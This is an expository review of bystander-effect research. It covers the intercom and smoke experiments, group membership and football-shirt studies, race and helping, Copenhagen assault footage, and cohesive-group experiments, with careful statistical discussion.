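# Group membership, expertise and competence as influences on whether bystanders help

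## What the bystander effect is, and how to tell whether a trait changes it

The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help someone in trouble when other potential helpers are present. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies in laboratories and public places, and more recently by watching footage from street cameras. Many studies show the effect on average, but its size varies a good deal with the situation and with who the bystanders are. People who share a group with the victim or the other bystanders may be exceptions, as may people with the skills the emergency calls for, such as nurses. Some professional communities, including AI researchers, fit both descriptions. Whether AI researchers should be quicker than other people to act on the dangers of their own technology depends partly on what this research found about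 groups and skill.

That research grew out of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had watched and that none had called the police. Commentators blamed moral decay and city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause. Later work left it unclear whether any neighbours heard the cries and failed to alert the police, according to Barleben and O'Mahony's open-textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*, but the experiments' results do not depend on the newspaper story.

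### The first experiments and three explanations

Darley and Latané had each student sit alone in a room and discuss college life with others over an intercom. The student then heard another participant apparently have an epileptic seizure, choke and go quiet. All the other voices were recordings. Of the students who believed they alone had heard the seizure, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The three conditions had only 13, 26 and 13 students, so the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages.

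In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did so when they sat with two confederates (people working for the experimenter who posed as participants) who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in just 38% of the groups.

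Psychologists usually explain such results by three processes. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which a person feels less personally obliged to act because others could act instead. The intercom experiment comes close to isolating this process, since the students knew others were listening but could not find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané added that blame for doing nothing also spreads across a group, and that each listener could assume someone else had already gone for help.

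Pluralistic ignorance occurs only when bystanders can see one another. Each is privately unsure but reads the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Three students in a room filling with smoke, each trying to look composed, can convince one another that there is no emergency. Evaluation apprehension is the fear that others will think badly of someone who acts wrongly or needlessly in front of them. Darley and Latané thought it affected students even over the intercom, where they worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment.

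Many of the students who never left their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so indifference explains little of their failure to help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. The response rates contradict this, which is a reason to be cautious about people's own accounts of why they did or did not act.

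Skill could affect helping at several stages. In 1970 Latané and Darley described helping as a series of steps in which a bystander notices the event, interprets it as an emergency, accepts responsibility, judges whether he or she is able to help, and decides to do it. Training clearly affects the fourth step, and it may also affect the second, because a trained person can recognise a seizure without looking to see how others react. When Darley and Latané gave their participants a checklist of thoughts that might have crossed their minds, 18 of 65 ticked "I didn't know what to do" and 26 ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening". Training ought to reduce these doubts, but it may or may not make a person less sensitive to the presence of others.

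### Helping more versus minding the others less

A trait has a main effect when it raises or lowers helping whether or not others are present. It is a moderator when it changes how much the presence of others reduces helping. Suppose nurses help 80% of the time both alone and with others present, while other people fall from 80% to 40%. Skill then moderates the bystander effect, which disappears among nurses. Suppose instead that nurses fall from 90% to 60% and other people from 60% to 30%. Nurses help more in both conditions, but the presence of others reduces helping by 30 percentage points in both groups. Skill then has a main effect and does not moderate the bystander effect.

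An experimenter who tested people only with others present could not tell these two situations apart. Nurses would help 80% of the time and non-nurses 40% in the first situation, compared with 60% and 30% in the second, so nurses would help twice as often in both. Detecting a moderator takes four groups: skilled people alone, skilled people with others, unskilled people alone, and unskilled people with others. Many studies of helping lack at least one of these groups.

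The comparison can also depend on how the drop in helping is measured. In the second example both groups lose 30 points, but the nurses lose a third of their initial helping and the others lose half, so the nurses look less affected. In odds (the chance of helping divided by the chance of not helping), the nurses fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six, and the others fall from 1.5 to about 0.43, a factor of three and a half, so the nurses look more affected. When one group's helping doesn't change and the other's does, as in the first example, the groups differ on any measure, but smaller differences may depend on the measure used.

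Darley and Latané compared students' speed of response with 16 measures of personality and background, including scales of social responsibility and authoritarianism. Students who grew up in larger communities responded more slowly (r = −0.26), but this was the only significant correlation, and chance alone would produce about one in 16 tests. The analysis adjusted response times within each condition and then pooled them, so it tested for main effects. It could not show whether, say, highly responsible students slowed down less as the group grew, and with 13 participants in the largest-group condition, the experiment was too small to detect this reliably. The findings are therefore not good evidence that character does not matter to the bystander effect, though writers often cite them that way.

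### One person's chance of helping and the victim's chance of help

The bystander effect is a claim about each individual. A victim cares whether anybody comes, and five hesitant people may still be a better prospect than one willing one. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, and each decides independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

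Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a given person does nothing, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* people do nothing. Subtracting that result from 1 gives the chance that at least one person helps.

Darley and Latané applied this formula to the intercom results. With their figures for the end of the seizure, a lone bystander gives the victim an 85% chance of help, two bystanders who each respond 62% of the time give 86%, and five who each respond 31% of the time give 84%. Each bystander in the group of five is almost two thirds less likely to respond than a lone bystander, but the victim's chance of help is nearly the same. Help takes longer to come from the larger group, however. By 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone bystander would have gone for help in about half of cases, and a group of five in none.

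It is reasonable to assume that people in separate rooms decide independently, but the assumption fails when bystanders can watch each other. In the smoke experiment, 75% of lone students raised the alarm. If company had made no difference, someone would have raised it in about 98% of the three-person groups, but someone did in only 38%. Solving the formula for each person's chance of raising the alarm gives about 15%, but this isn't a true individual probability, since the three were plainly influencing one another.

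In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) applied the distinction to the experiments that Latané and Nida had reviewed in 1981. They had concluded that a victim is generally more likely to get help from a single witness than from a group, but Stalder found that they had calculated one of their averages by dividing a sum of 24 values by 23. After the correction, in experiments where bystanders knew of each other but could not communicate, victims got help 82% of the time from a lone bystander and 89% of the time from a group, a statistically significant difference. As the number of bystanders rose in these experiments, the victim's chance of getting help rose (r = 0.34), while each individual's chance of helping fell (r = −0.53).

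The groups in those experiments were imaginary. Researchers tested one real person at a time, and Latané and Nida calculated the group's figure with the formula above, so the advantage of numbers depends on assuming that bystanders act independently. Stalder partly answers this objection with studies of requests for help by e-mail and over the internet, two of which used real groups of recipients and showed the same pattern. Where bystanders could see or talk to each other, the victim's chance of help hardly varied with group size, and in Latané and Nida's paired comparisons victims were still more likely to get help from a lone witness than from a group. Stalder regards the general question of safety in numbers as unresolved, which seems right.

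Street footage shows that the chance that a particular bystander helps can be very different from the chance that anyone does. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, in *Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*, studied recordings of 81 assaults in central Copenhagen. Each bystander was less likely to step in when more people were present, but at least one stepped in at 85% of the assaults. The review article *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites a similar figure, just over 90%, from camera footage of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. The first measure is needed to predict whether a particular doctor or engineer will speak up, and the second to predict whether anyone will respond to a danger.

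### How large the effect is, and what is known to alter it

Barleben and O'Mahony's summary of Latané and Nida's review says that people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons, with helping rates of about 75% for individuals and under 53% for groups. Thirty years later, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 independent effect sizes from over 7,700 participants and found an overall effect of g = −0.35.

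Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. The minus sign means that people helped less when others were present. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so this effect is about midway between the two. By a standard conversion, if 75% of people help when alone, an effect of this size would lower that to roughly 61% when others are present.

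Fischer and colleagues obtained the number from a fixed-effects model, which treats every study as a measurement of one true effect. That assumption fits poorly with their other findings, because the effect clearly differed between kinds of situation. It was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when a perpetrator was present, and when the possible harm from stepping in was physical. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than confederates told to stay passive. Few real crowds include people with such instructions, so the more dramatic laboratory figures, such as the 10% in the smoke-filled room, should be applied to them with caution.

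Some later writers make stronger claims about danger than Fischer and colleagues do in the abstract of their meta-analysis. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, an analysis of the witnesses to that police killing, treats the meta-analysis as proof that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. In Copenhagen, Liebst and colleagues predicted that bystanders would be more likely to step in when more people were there, but they found the ordinary bystander effect. Danger seems to weaken the effect in staged emergencies but does not reliably remove it on the street.

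Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers. They list this among the situations in which other people offer welcome physical support to whoever steps in, so they seem to mean that the bystanders knew each other. Experiments on close-knit groups are designed to vary this relationship. Liebst and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, whether the bystander knew the victim made no difference to the size of the effect. The two results are compatible, because knowing the victim may make a person far more likely to help, alone or in a crowd, without reducing the crowd's influence.

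The Copenhagen recordings are consistent with that reading but do not prove it. Bystanders with a social tie to someone in the fight had more than 20 times the odds of intervening that strangers had, and the odds were lower when more bystanders were present. The model included separate terms for social ties and the number of people present but no term for their interaction, so it cannot show whether a crowd deters friends less than strangers. Fischer and colleagues report no result for competence in their abstract, and the case that skill moderates the effect depends heavily on individual experiments, including one that compared nurses with other students.

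## Sharing a group with the person in trouble

Social psychologists have asked whether a bystander treats a stranger differently when they belong to the same group, such as a nationality, a race or the supporters of a football club. Most people who witness a public emergency do not know the victim, so shared membership could matter more often than friendship does. Most of the experiments can show only whether shared membership changes helping overall, not whether it changes the size of the bystander effect.

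Some early evidence concerned small favours. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Levine, Prosser and colleagues describe studies from the early 1970s in which Hornstein and colleagues left questionnaires in a largely Jewish part of Brooklyn, as if someone had lost them. Passers-by were more likely to post a questionnaire if its answers were pro-Israeli than if they were pro-Arab. Posting a letter is quick and safe, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave in emergencies.

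### Who counts as "us"

Self-categorisation theory, which John Turner and colleagues set out in 1987, starts from how people classify themselves. The same man may think of himself as an individual, a Liverpool supporter, a European or a human being. His salient identity is the one uppermost in his mind at a given moment, and it changes with his surroundings.

The theory uses a quantity called the metacontrast ratio to explain how. For any set of people,

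metacontrast ratio = average difference between members and non-members ÷ average difference among members

where the differences are those an observer perceives. The higher the ratio, the more likely the observer is to see the set as a group. The answer depends on who else is there. At a match between Manchester United and Liverpool, the differences between the two sets of supporters stand out. Among people who find football tedious, a few supporters of each club look much more alike.

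A person's salient identity determines whom they see as part of their in-group. A United supporter sees a Liverpool supporter as an outsider when he is thinking of himself as a United supporter, but as a fellow group member when he is thinking of himself as a football fan.

Finally, people treat what happens to members of their own group as relevant to themselves. Levine and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Stapel, Reicher and Spears, in which people were more likely to think that an accident could happen to them when the victim belonged to their group. A bystander who sees the victim as a fellow group member should therefore be more concerned and feel more responsible for doing something. Levine and colleagues say they don't know which feeling explains this, but they list similarity, sympathy, a sense of common fate and a sense that self and other are interchangeable as candidates.

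An older theory, the arousal and cost-reward model of Piliavin and colleagues, also accounts for group membership. In this model, another person's distress makes a bystander unpleasantly tense, and the bystander looks for the response that relieves the tension with the best balance of costs and rewards. A later version added "we-ness", a feeling of connection with another person or of belonging to the same group. We-ness makes the victim's distress more upsetting. It also raises the cost of doing nothing, because the bystander feels more responsible, and lowers the cost of helping, because the victim seems more familiar.

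Both theories predict more help for in-group members. In the cost-reward model, we-ness is one factor in an individual's calculation, whereas self-categorisation theory emphasises that group boundaries can move. An experimenter should therefore be able to change who gets help by changing how bystanders think of themselves. A defender of the cost-reward model could reply that moving the boundary also changes the tension and the costs, which the model does not rule out.

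Evidence about emotion might separate the two explanations. In *Identity, place, and bystander intervention*, Levine and Thompson (2004) found that people whose European identity was made salient were more likely to offer money after disasters in Europe, but their emotional response did not differ. That counts against arousal as the explanation, though offering money after a distant disaster is very different from hearing a stranger scream in the next room.

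Interest in relationships also came from a real case. *Rethinking bystander nonintervention* (1999) examined the testimony that 38 bystanders gave at the trial of two ten-year-old boys for the murder of two-year-old James Bulger. It attributed their failure to intervene to how they interpreted the situation, and criticised earlier research for concentrating on how many people were present.

### The football-shirt experiments

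Levine and colleagues tested how moving the group boundary affects real behaviour. They put up posters at Lancaster University asking for supporters of any Premier League football club, then invited only Manchester United supporters, without telling them that other fans had been excluded. The 45 participants were male students aged 18 to 21. Each came alone, wrote about why he supported his team, and completed a scale of how strongly he identified with its other fans. These tasks made his identity as a United supporter salient.

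An experimenter then sent the student to another building to watch a video about football crowds. As he walked there, a jogger with muddy legs ran down a grass bank about 15 feet from him, slipped, clutched his ankle and shouted in pain. The jogger, a confederate, wore either a United shirt, a plain sports shirt or the shirt of Liverpool, United's great rival. Three hidden observers recorded whether the student noticed the fall, and whether he walked on or stopped to ask or help. The research team kept everyone else out of the area.

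Of the students who noticed, 12 of 13 helped the man in the United shirt, compared with 4 of 12 for the plain shirt and 3 of 10 for the Liverpool shirt. The United shirt's differences from the other two were both statistically significant. Students were not meaningfully less likely to help the man in the Liverpool shirt than in the plain one, so they seem to have favoured fellow United fans without treating Liverpool fans worse than anyone else.

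Levine and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 32 more United supporters, but the instructions and questionnaires concerned football fans in general. Eight of 10 helped the man in the United shirt, 7 of 10 helped the man in the Liverpool shirt, and only 2 of 9 helped the man in the plain shirt. As the theory predicts, the students helped a Liverpool supporter about as often as a fellow United supporter. The broader focus on football fans did not bring more help to the man with no visible link to football.

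| Salient identity | Students counted | United shirt | Plain shirt | Liverpool shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United supporter | Those who noticed | 12 of 13 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| United supporter | Everyone | 12 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Football fan | Those who noticed | 8 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| Football fan | Everyone | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 12 |

The published analysis leaves out students who the observers judged had not noticed the fall. When the United identity was salient, ten students were excluded: two who were shown the United shirt, three the plain shirt and five the Liverpool shirt. This is a weakness because the observers knew which shirt each student would see. A student who saw a Liverpool shirt and kept his eyes on the path might have looked like someone who hadn't noticed. Counting every student removes the problem, because those who did not notice and those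 who walked on both count as not helping. The helping rates become 80% for the United shirt, 27% for the plain shirt and 20% for the Liverpool shirt, and the advantage of the United shirt is still clearly significant.

The football-fan result is more fragile. The most important comparison for the theory is between the Liverpool shirt and the plain shirt, and Levine and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.037). If the three excluded students are counted as not helping, the same test gives p = 0.07. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p = 0.07 for the published counts and p = 0.10 with the excluded students added. The rise in help for the Liverpool shirt, from 3 of 10 to 7 of 10, also compares two separate experiments, and students were not randomly assigned between them. These experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that people help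 their own group than that an experimenter can change whom people see as part of it.

The observers disagreed about how to classify 5 of the 45 students and 4 of the 32, and settled these cases by majority. Observers who did not know the condition would have been better, but a student who stops and speaks to an injured man is hard to mistake for one who walks past, so the observers' knowledge of the shirts probably did not create the large gap.

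How strongly a student identified with other fans did not predict whether he helped, but this was a poor test of the identity theory. With the United identity salient, 94% of the students scored between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, so their scores varied little. The analysis also pooled all three shirts, although the theory predicts that committed supporters will be more helpful only to other United supporters. Among the students who saw the United shirt fall, only one did not help, so no measure could have predicted much in that group.

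Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions may have prompted considerate behaviour. They told the football-fan participants that research usually dwelt on hooliganism and that this study would look at the good side of being a fan. If this had made participants more considerate in general, the man in the plain shirt should have benefited, and he did not. The instructions could still have suggested that football fans look after each other, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that suggestion from the effect of the change of category.

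In the United experiment, the students who saw the fall were equally likely to call it serious whichever shirt the victim wore. Shared identity therefore does not seem to have increased helping by making the injury look worse, although the students gave these opinions after they had helped or walked on.

No direct replication of the shirt experiments appears to have been published, which is a serious gap for a finding that rests on 77 students at one university. The experiments show that a shared group raises helping by people who are alone. No other bystander was ever in view, so they did not test whether a shared group changes the effect of other bystanders on helping.

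### Attacks in imagination and in virtual reality

Levine had earlier studied shared groups in violent situations, where staging a realistic emergency is much harder. In *Self-categorization and bystander non-intervention* (2002), Levine, Cassidy and colleagues found that participants were more likely to say they would help victims of violence described as members of their own group. Darley and Latané's students misjudged how much other people had influenced them, which is a reason to trust these stated intentions less than the behaviour in the shirt experiments.

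*Promoting Intervention Against Violent Crime* (Levine, Reicher and colleagues, 2002), a summary of the wider research programme, also covers bystanders who share a group with the attacker. These bystanders were unlikely to step in if their group's norms treated the violence as legitimate, and more likely to do so if the violence broke those norms or brought shame on the group.

Slater, Rovira and colleagues (2013), in *Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, got closer to real behaviour by staging an attack in virtual reality. They recruited 40 male supporters of Arsenal, a London football club. Each entered a life-size virtual bar, where a computer-generated man talked to him about football for a few minutes. For half the participants, this man wore an Arsenal shirt and was enthusiastic about the club, while for the others he wore a plain red shirt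 and was lukewarm about it. A second virtual man then started an argument with the first and eventually pushed him violently against a wall.

The researchers counted how often each participant spoke up or moved towards the two men. Among the 38 with usable recordings, participants made an average of 6.5 physical interventions for the Arsenal supporter and 2.3 for the other man, a significant difference. The averages for verbal interventions were 5.8 and 2.9, but that difference was not significant. The result agrees with those of the shirt experiments, which used a less dangerous setting. However, the researchers did not compare the share of participants who intervened at all.

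Its interpretation is less clear, because the two conditions differed in more than group membership. When the victim wore an Arsenal shirt, the attacker picked on his support for the club, so participants also heard their own club insulted. They tended to be confrontational, while participants in the other condition were more inclined to calm things down. Some of the extra interventions may have been to defend Arsenal rather than the victim.

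Participants who thought the Arsenal supporter was looking to them for help intervened more often, but there was no such increase with the other victim. In half the trials the researchers programmed the victim to glance at the participant, but this did not significantly affect the number of interventions or whether participants thought he wanted help. Participants' belief that the victim was looking to them might be a sign of the felt responsibility that the theory describes. However, they reported it afterwards, and someone who had just intervened might well have remembered an appeal for help.

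### Race and the presence of other bystanders

Experiments on race include the comparison that the football studies lack. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio studied what they called aversive racism, in which white people who regard themselves as unprejudiced have negative feelings about black people. Such people do not want to act in a way they would recognise as racist, so discrimination should appear mainly when they have another excuse for not helping, such as the presence of other bystanders.

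Macmillan's textbook page *Evidence for Aversive Racism* describes a 1977 experiment in which white participants were equally likely to help a black or a white victim when they were the only people able to help. When they believed that others had also heard the cry for help, they were less likely to help if the victim was black. The others were supposedly in separate rooms, as in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment.

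Johnson, Gaertner and Dovidio (1978), in *The Subtlety of White Racism*, put the other bystanders in the same room as the participant. The participants were white women at the University of Delaware who thought the study was about extrasensory perception. A black or white confederate went to another room to receive "messages", while the participant stayed behind alone or with three white confederates. Over a loudspeaker, the participant heard the woman in the other room say that a stack of chairs was about to fall, then screams, a crash, a thud and silence. The three confederates, when present, did nothing. The experimenters recorded whether the participant left the room within three minutes.

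Every participant who was alone helped, 13 of 13 when the victim was black and 15 of 15 when she was white. With the passive confederates in the room, 12 of 13 helped the white victim but only 7 of 15 helped the black victim. The confederates' presence therefore reduced helping by 8 percentage points for the white victim and 53 for the black victim, a statistically significant difference.

When everyone in a condition helps, the helping rate can hide a preference, but the response times here show little sign of one. Lone participants reached the door after about 12 seconds for the black victim and 14 for the white one. Participants also rated the two victims' injuries as similarly serious. Johnson and colleagues therefore suspected that participants recognised the emergency but accepted the others' inaction more readily when the victim was black.

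The participants wore heart monitors, and their heart rates bear on the idea that we-ness works through arousal. In the presence of the passive confederates, average heart rate rose by about 10 beats a minute for the white victim and 2 for the black victim. Among lone participants, it rose by just under 4 for both. The overall statistical test was only marginal (p < 0.09), and the pattern was absent in the first ten seconds after the last scream. If the difference is real, it developed later, while the participants sat with the passive confederates.

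In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues showed participants the same accident on closed-circuit television, with the victim lying motionless on the floor. All participants who were alone helped. With passive confederates present, 8 of 10 helped the black victim and 11 of 11 helped the white victim, a difference that was not significant. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on speed. With confederates present, participants stood up after an average of 54 seconds for the black victim and 12 seconds for the white victim, compared with about 7 and 4 seconds when alone.

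The loudspeaker experiment's averages add up only if participants who never helped were counted as taking the full 180 seconds. If the television experiment used the same rule, the two women who did not help account for about three quarters of the 42-second gap. The television experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of moderation than the loudspeaker one. Seeing the victim seems to have led nearly everybody to help, whatever the others did.

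Johnson and colleagues describe the loudspeaker experiment as a partial replication of an experiment Gaertner published in 1975. The pattern has now appeared in at least three experiments, but all came from the same circle of researchers. The passive confederates in Delaware were white, like the participants, and the design cannot show how much of the confederates' influence depended on their shared race.

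Later research supports the role of excuses more than a general racial preference. Saucier, Miller and Doucet, in *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks* (2005), combined 48 tests and found almost no overall discrimination against black people (d = 0.03, on nearly the same scale as Hedges' g). Discrimination was more likely when participants could justify not helping by something other than race, such as the greater time or risk involved. The presence of other potential helpers is a similar justification.

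However, discrimination can increase as emergencies become more serious. *Racing to help* (2008) reports three studies with staged emergencies of varying severity. As severity increased, white participants gave black victims slower and poorer help relative to the help they gave white victims. The television experiment had instead suggested that an obvious and frightening accident leads nearly everyone to help. *Racing to help* links the gap to the strong aversion white participants felt when the emergency was severe and the victim was black.

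*Racial Factors in Helping Behavior* (Wegner and Crano, 1975) reports a field experiment on a university campus in which white bystanders helped black and white victims equally, while black bystanders helped black victims more than white ones. Wegner and Crano suggested that black students might be an unusually cohesive group. If so, helping may depend on the strength of the bond within a group as well as on shared membership, since both black and white students could recognise a member of their own race.

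The race and football results seem to conflict. White participants who were alone in Delaware helped black and white victims at similar rates, but United supporters who were alone at Lancaster were much more likely to help a victim in a United shirt. One likely reason is that the emergencies differed. Everyone helps when a woman screams and a stack of chairs crashes down, but only about a third of students stop for a jogger with a hurt ankle if he isn't wearing a United shirt. Group membership can matter more when the case for helping is weaker. Racial discrimination would also threaten people's view of themselves as decent in a way that ignoring a man in a plain shirt does not.

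### Friends and strangers in street fights

The recordings of assaults in Copenhagen show real emergencies with crowds present. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) report on 764 bystanders in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, the published version of the study. They coded everyone who intervened and a random sample of those who did not, weighted to represent the rest. Bystanders had a social tie if they knew someone in the fight, even if they had only met earlier that day. Because these ties are personal relationships, the study does not test whether strangers who share a category help each other more.

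The odds ratio of 20 for a social tie has a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 42. If a stranger had a 10% chance of intervening, someone with a tie in the same situation would have a chance of about 70%, which is seven times as high rather than twenty. After the researchers adjusted for gender, crowding, distance from the fight and other factors, the odds ratio was still above 18.

The recordings also showed a bystander effect. In the model, about 27 additional bystanders (two standard deviations) multiplied a person's odds of intervening by 0.28, so ten more would reduce the odds by a little over a third. It would take about 65 more people to cancel the effect of one tie, which is close to the full range in the recordings, from 1 to 76 bystanders.

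The decline could occur without diffusion of responsibility. Liebst and colleagues suggest that a typical fight needs only about three people to calm it, so more helpers would be unnecessary. If exactly three people stepped in at every fight, each bystander's chance of doing so would be 50% in a group of six and 17% in a group of 18, even if all of them felt equally responsible. They propose timing each action on the recordings to see whether people hold back once others have stepped in, which would help separate the two explanations.

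It is also quite possible that the twentyfold figure for social ties is too high. Coders identified ties from signs like moving in step, standing close together and paying attention to the same things. Liebst and colleagues warn that the coders, against their instructions, may have concluded that people knew each other because one of them intervened. The coders used police files to settle unclear cases and found few discrepancies. They also agreed perfectly about ties in the sample that two of them coded, but both could have made the same mistake. Even so, this error is unlikely to have created the whole association.

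Bystanders with a tie to someone in the fight were much more likely than strangers to intervene, but some of them did so aggressively. Compared with strangers, they had about 15 times the odds of only trying to calm the fight, 36 times the odds of only joining in aggressively, and 94 times the odds of doing both. The last two estimates are very imprecise because few bystanders did either. Larger numbers of bystanders reduced calming interventions but had no clear effect on purely aggressive ones.

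## Sharing a group with the other bystanders

Bystanders can have ties to each other as well as to the victim. Most experiments on the bystander effect used groups of strangers, who had little reason to care what the others thought of them once the session ended. Some psychologists have argued that when bystanders like each other or identify with the same group, each becomes more likely to help as the number of bystanders grows. But some experiments have found that being with similar people makes bystanders less likely to help.

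### Why a close group might help more as it grows

In *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention*, Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer (1983) set out the argument for a reversal. Earlier research had found that people follow social norms more closely in cohesive groups, whose members are strongly attracted to one another and to the group. One such norm is the social-responsibility norm, which says that people should help those who need and depend on their help. Bystanders in a cohesive group should therefore be more likely to help in an emergency, even if the victim is an outsider.

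Rutkowski and colleagues drew on a claim from a 1967 book by Jones and Gerard that the pressure to conform in a cohesive group may increase as the group grows, especially from two people to three or four. An extra bystander would then give the others one more person to leave the job to, but would also add to the pressure to do what the group thinks right. Among strangers that pressure is weak, so larger groups help less. In a cohesive group, the pressure might cancel or outweigh the diffusion of responsibility.

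This argument predicts more helping only if the group's norm is to help. Rutkowski and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment by Berkowitz in which cohesive groups produced more than less cohesive ones when the group's norm was to produce a lot, and less when the norm was to produce little. If bystanders share a rule against interfering, for instance in a couple's quarrel or a fellow professional's work, a larger and closer group should help less.

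### An accident overheard by pairs and fours

Rutkowski and colleagues tested the argument on 144 male undergraduates in Chicago, who arrived six at a time. In the cohesive condition, the six men introduced themselves, talked for 20 minutes about college, housing and family life, and looked for at least three things they had in common. In the other condition, the men listened to a recording of one of these conversations instead of talking to each other.

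The experimenter then split them into pairs and groups of four. Participants walked past a maintenance worker on a ladder, and each went to a separate room with headphones, supposedly to work on problems before discussing them over an intercom. The experimenter said he would be away for 15 minutes. About two minutes later, participants heard a crash and the worker screaming that he couldn't move his ankle. A switch on each door recorded whether the participant left his room in the next two minutes.

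The victim, a worker, belonged to neither kind of group, so sharing a group could bond the bystanders with each other but not with the victim. As in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment, the participants could not see or hear each other react, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance.

| Group | Size | Participants who helped | Average response time | Victim's chance of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
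| Strangers | 2 | 55.2% (16 of 29) | 71 seconds | 80% |
| Strangers | 4 | 25.8% (8 of 31) | 95 seconds | 70% |
| Cohesive | 2 | 46.7% (14 of 30) | 77 seconds | 72% |
| Cohesive | 4 | 68.9% (20 of 29) | 57 seconds | 99% |

Strangers were less than half as likely to help in groups of four as in pairs, while members of cohesive groups were more likely to help in groups of four. The effect of group size differed significantly between strangers and cohesive groups (p < 0.004). Response times showed the same pattern, with anyone who stayed in his room counted as taking the full 120 seconds.

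The worker's chance of getting help is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each bystander's chance of helping and *n* is the number of bystanders. In a pair of strangers, each man had a 0.448 chance of doing nothing, so the chance that both did nothing was 0.448², or about 0.20, and the worker had an 80% chance of help. With four strangers, the chance that all did nothing was 0.742⁴, or about 0.30, so the worker's chance of help fell to 70%. In the cohesive groups, the chance that nobody helped was 0.533² (0.28) for a pair but only 0.311⁴ (0.01) for a group of four. A member of a cohesive group of four was less than three times as likely to help as a member of a group of four strangers, but the worker's risk of getting no help was about thirty times smaller.

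The 99% figure is probably a little too high, because the formula assumes that the four men decided independently. They couldn't communicate during the emergency, but they had just spent 20 minutes together, and some groups may have got on better than others, which would have made members of the same group tend to act alike. The statistical test has the same problem, because it treated each man as a separate case even though the men in the cohesive fours came from only nine conversations.

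The experiment provides stronger evidence that cohesiveness removed the effect of group size than that it reversed it. Helping fell significantly with group size among strangers (two-sided p = 0.02), but its rise in cohesive groups was not significant (two-sided p = 0.08). Rutkowski and colleagues report that cohesive groups of four responded significantly faster than cohesive pairs, but they used a one-sided test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives p = 0.10. Half of the pairs also came from extra sessions that had no groups of four, so assignment to group size was not fully random.

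Cohesive pairs in the experiment helped no more than pairs of strangers did. A single companion may have reduced helping in both kinds of pair, but the experiment could not have detected this because nobody heard the accident alone.

### Expecting others to help and feeling responsible anyway

Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had expected someone else to respond and how responsible they had felt. Members of cohesive groups gave higher ratings on both questions. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of diffusion of responsibility, which predicts that people feel less responsible when they expect someone else to respond. Perhaps members of a close group expect others to help because they think everyone in the group should, including themselves, whereas a stranger can use the same expectation as an excuse not to help.

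The ratings of responsibility do not support the rest of the explanation. Rutkowski and colleagues predicted that the sense of responsibility would rise with group size in cohesive groups and fall with it among strangers, and they conclude that it did rise in the cohesive groups. But group size made no significant difference to the ratings in either condition; the only significant difference was between cohesive groups and strangers overall. The conclusion is therefore based on who left their rooms. The higher ratings could also be a result of helping, since a man who has just helped someone is likely to say that he felt responsible.

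The brief exercise had a surprisingly large effect. On a seven-point scale, participants' wish to meet the same people again averaged 5.0 in the cohesive condition and 4.2 among the strangers. Although the strangers had not had a conversation, participants were also asked how much they had enjoyed it, and the gap on that question was wider.

The conversation may have encouraged helping for some reason other than attraction. The men got to know each other as individuals, and people who feel anonymous may find norms easier to ignore. Rutkowski and colleagues accept that this could be part of what cohesiveness means. They think it unlikely that participants helped because they expected to meet again, since the students all commuted to a large university and the experimenter had told them they would not see each other after the discussion. However, the participants expected to talk over the intercom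 within a quarter of an hour, so anyone who ignored the screams might have had to explain himself to people he had just got to know.

### Changing how much the victim needs help

If cohesiveness works by making people follow the social-responsibility norm, it should matter more when that norm is salient. In a second experiment, Rutkowski and colleagues tried to make the norm salient by increasing the victim's need. The participants were 48 men in groups of three, again either cohesive or made up of strangers. Before the accident, they overheard the worker tell the experimenter either that he had been in hospital and still felt weak, or that he had been on holiday and felt great.

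When the worker was weak, 7 of 8 members of cohesive groups helped him, compared with 0 of 7 strangers. When he was healthy, 2 of 6 members of cohesive groups helped, compared with 2 of 9 strangers. Cohesiveness made a significantly larger difference when the worker was weak (p < 0.012), as the theory predicts.

These numbers are so small because Rutkowski and colleagues excluded the 38% of participants who suspected the accident was staged, compared with 17% in the first experiment. They report that including the suspicious participants does not change the results in either experiment. They attribute the suspicion to the loudspeakers, which may have made the accident sound artificial, and to participants never seeing the worker.

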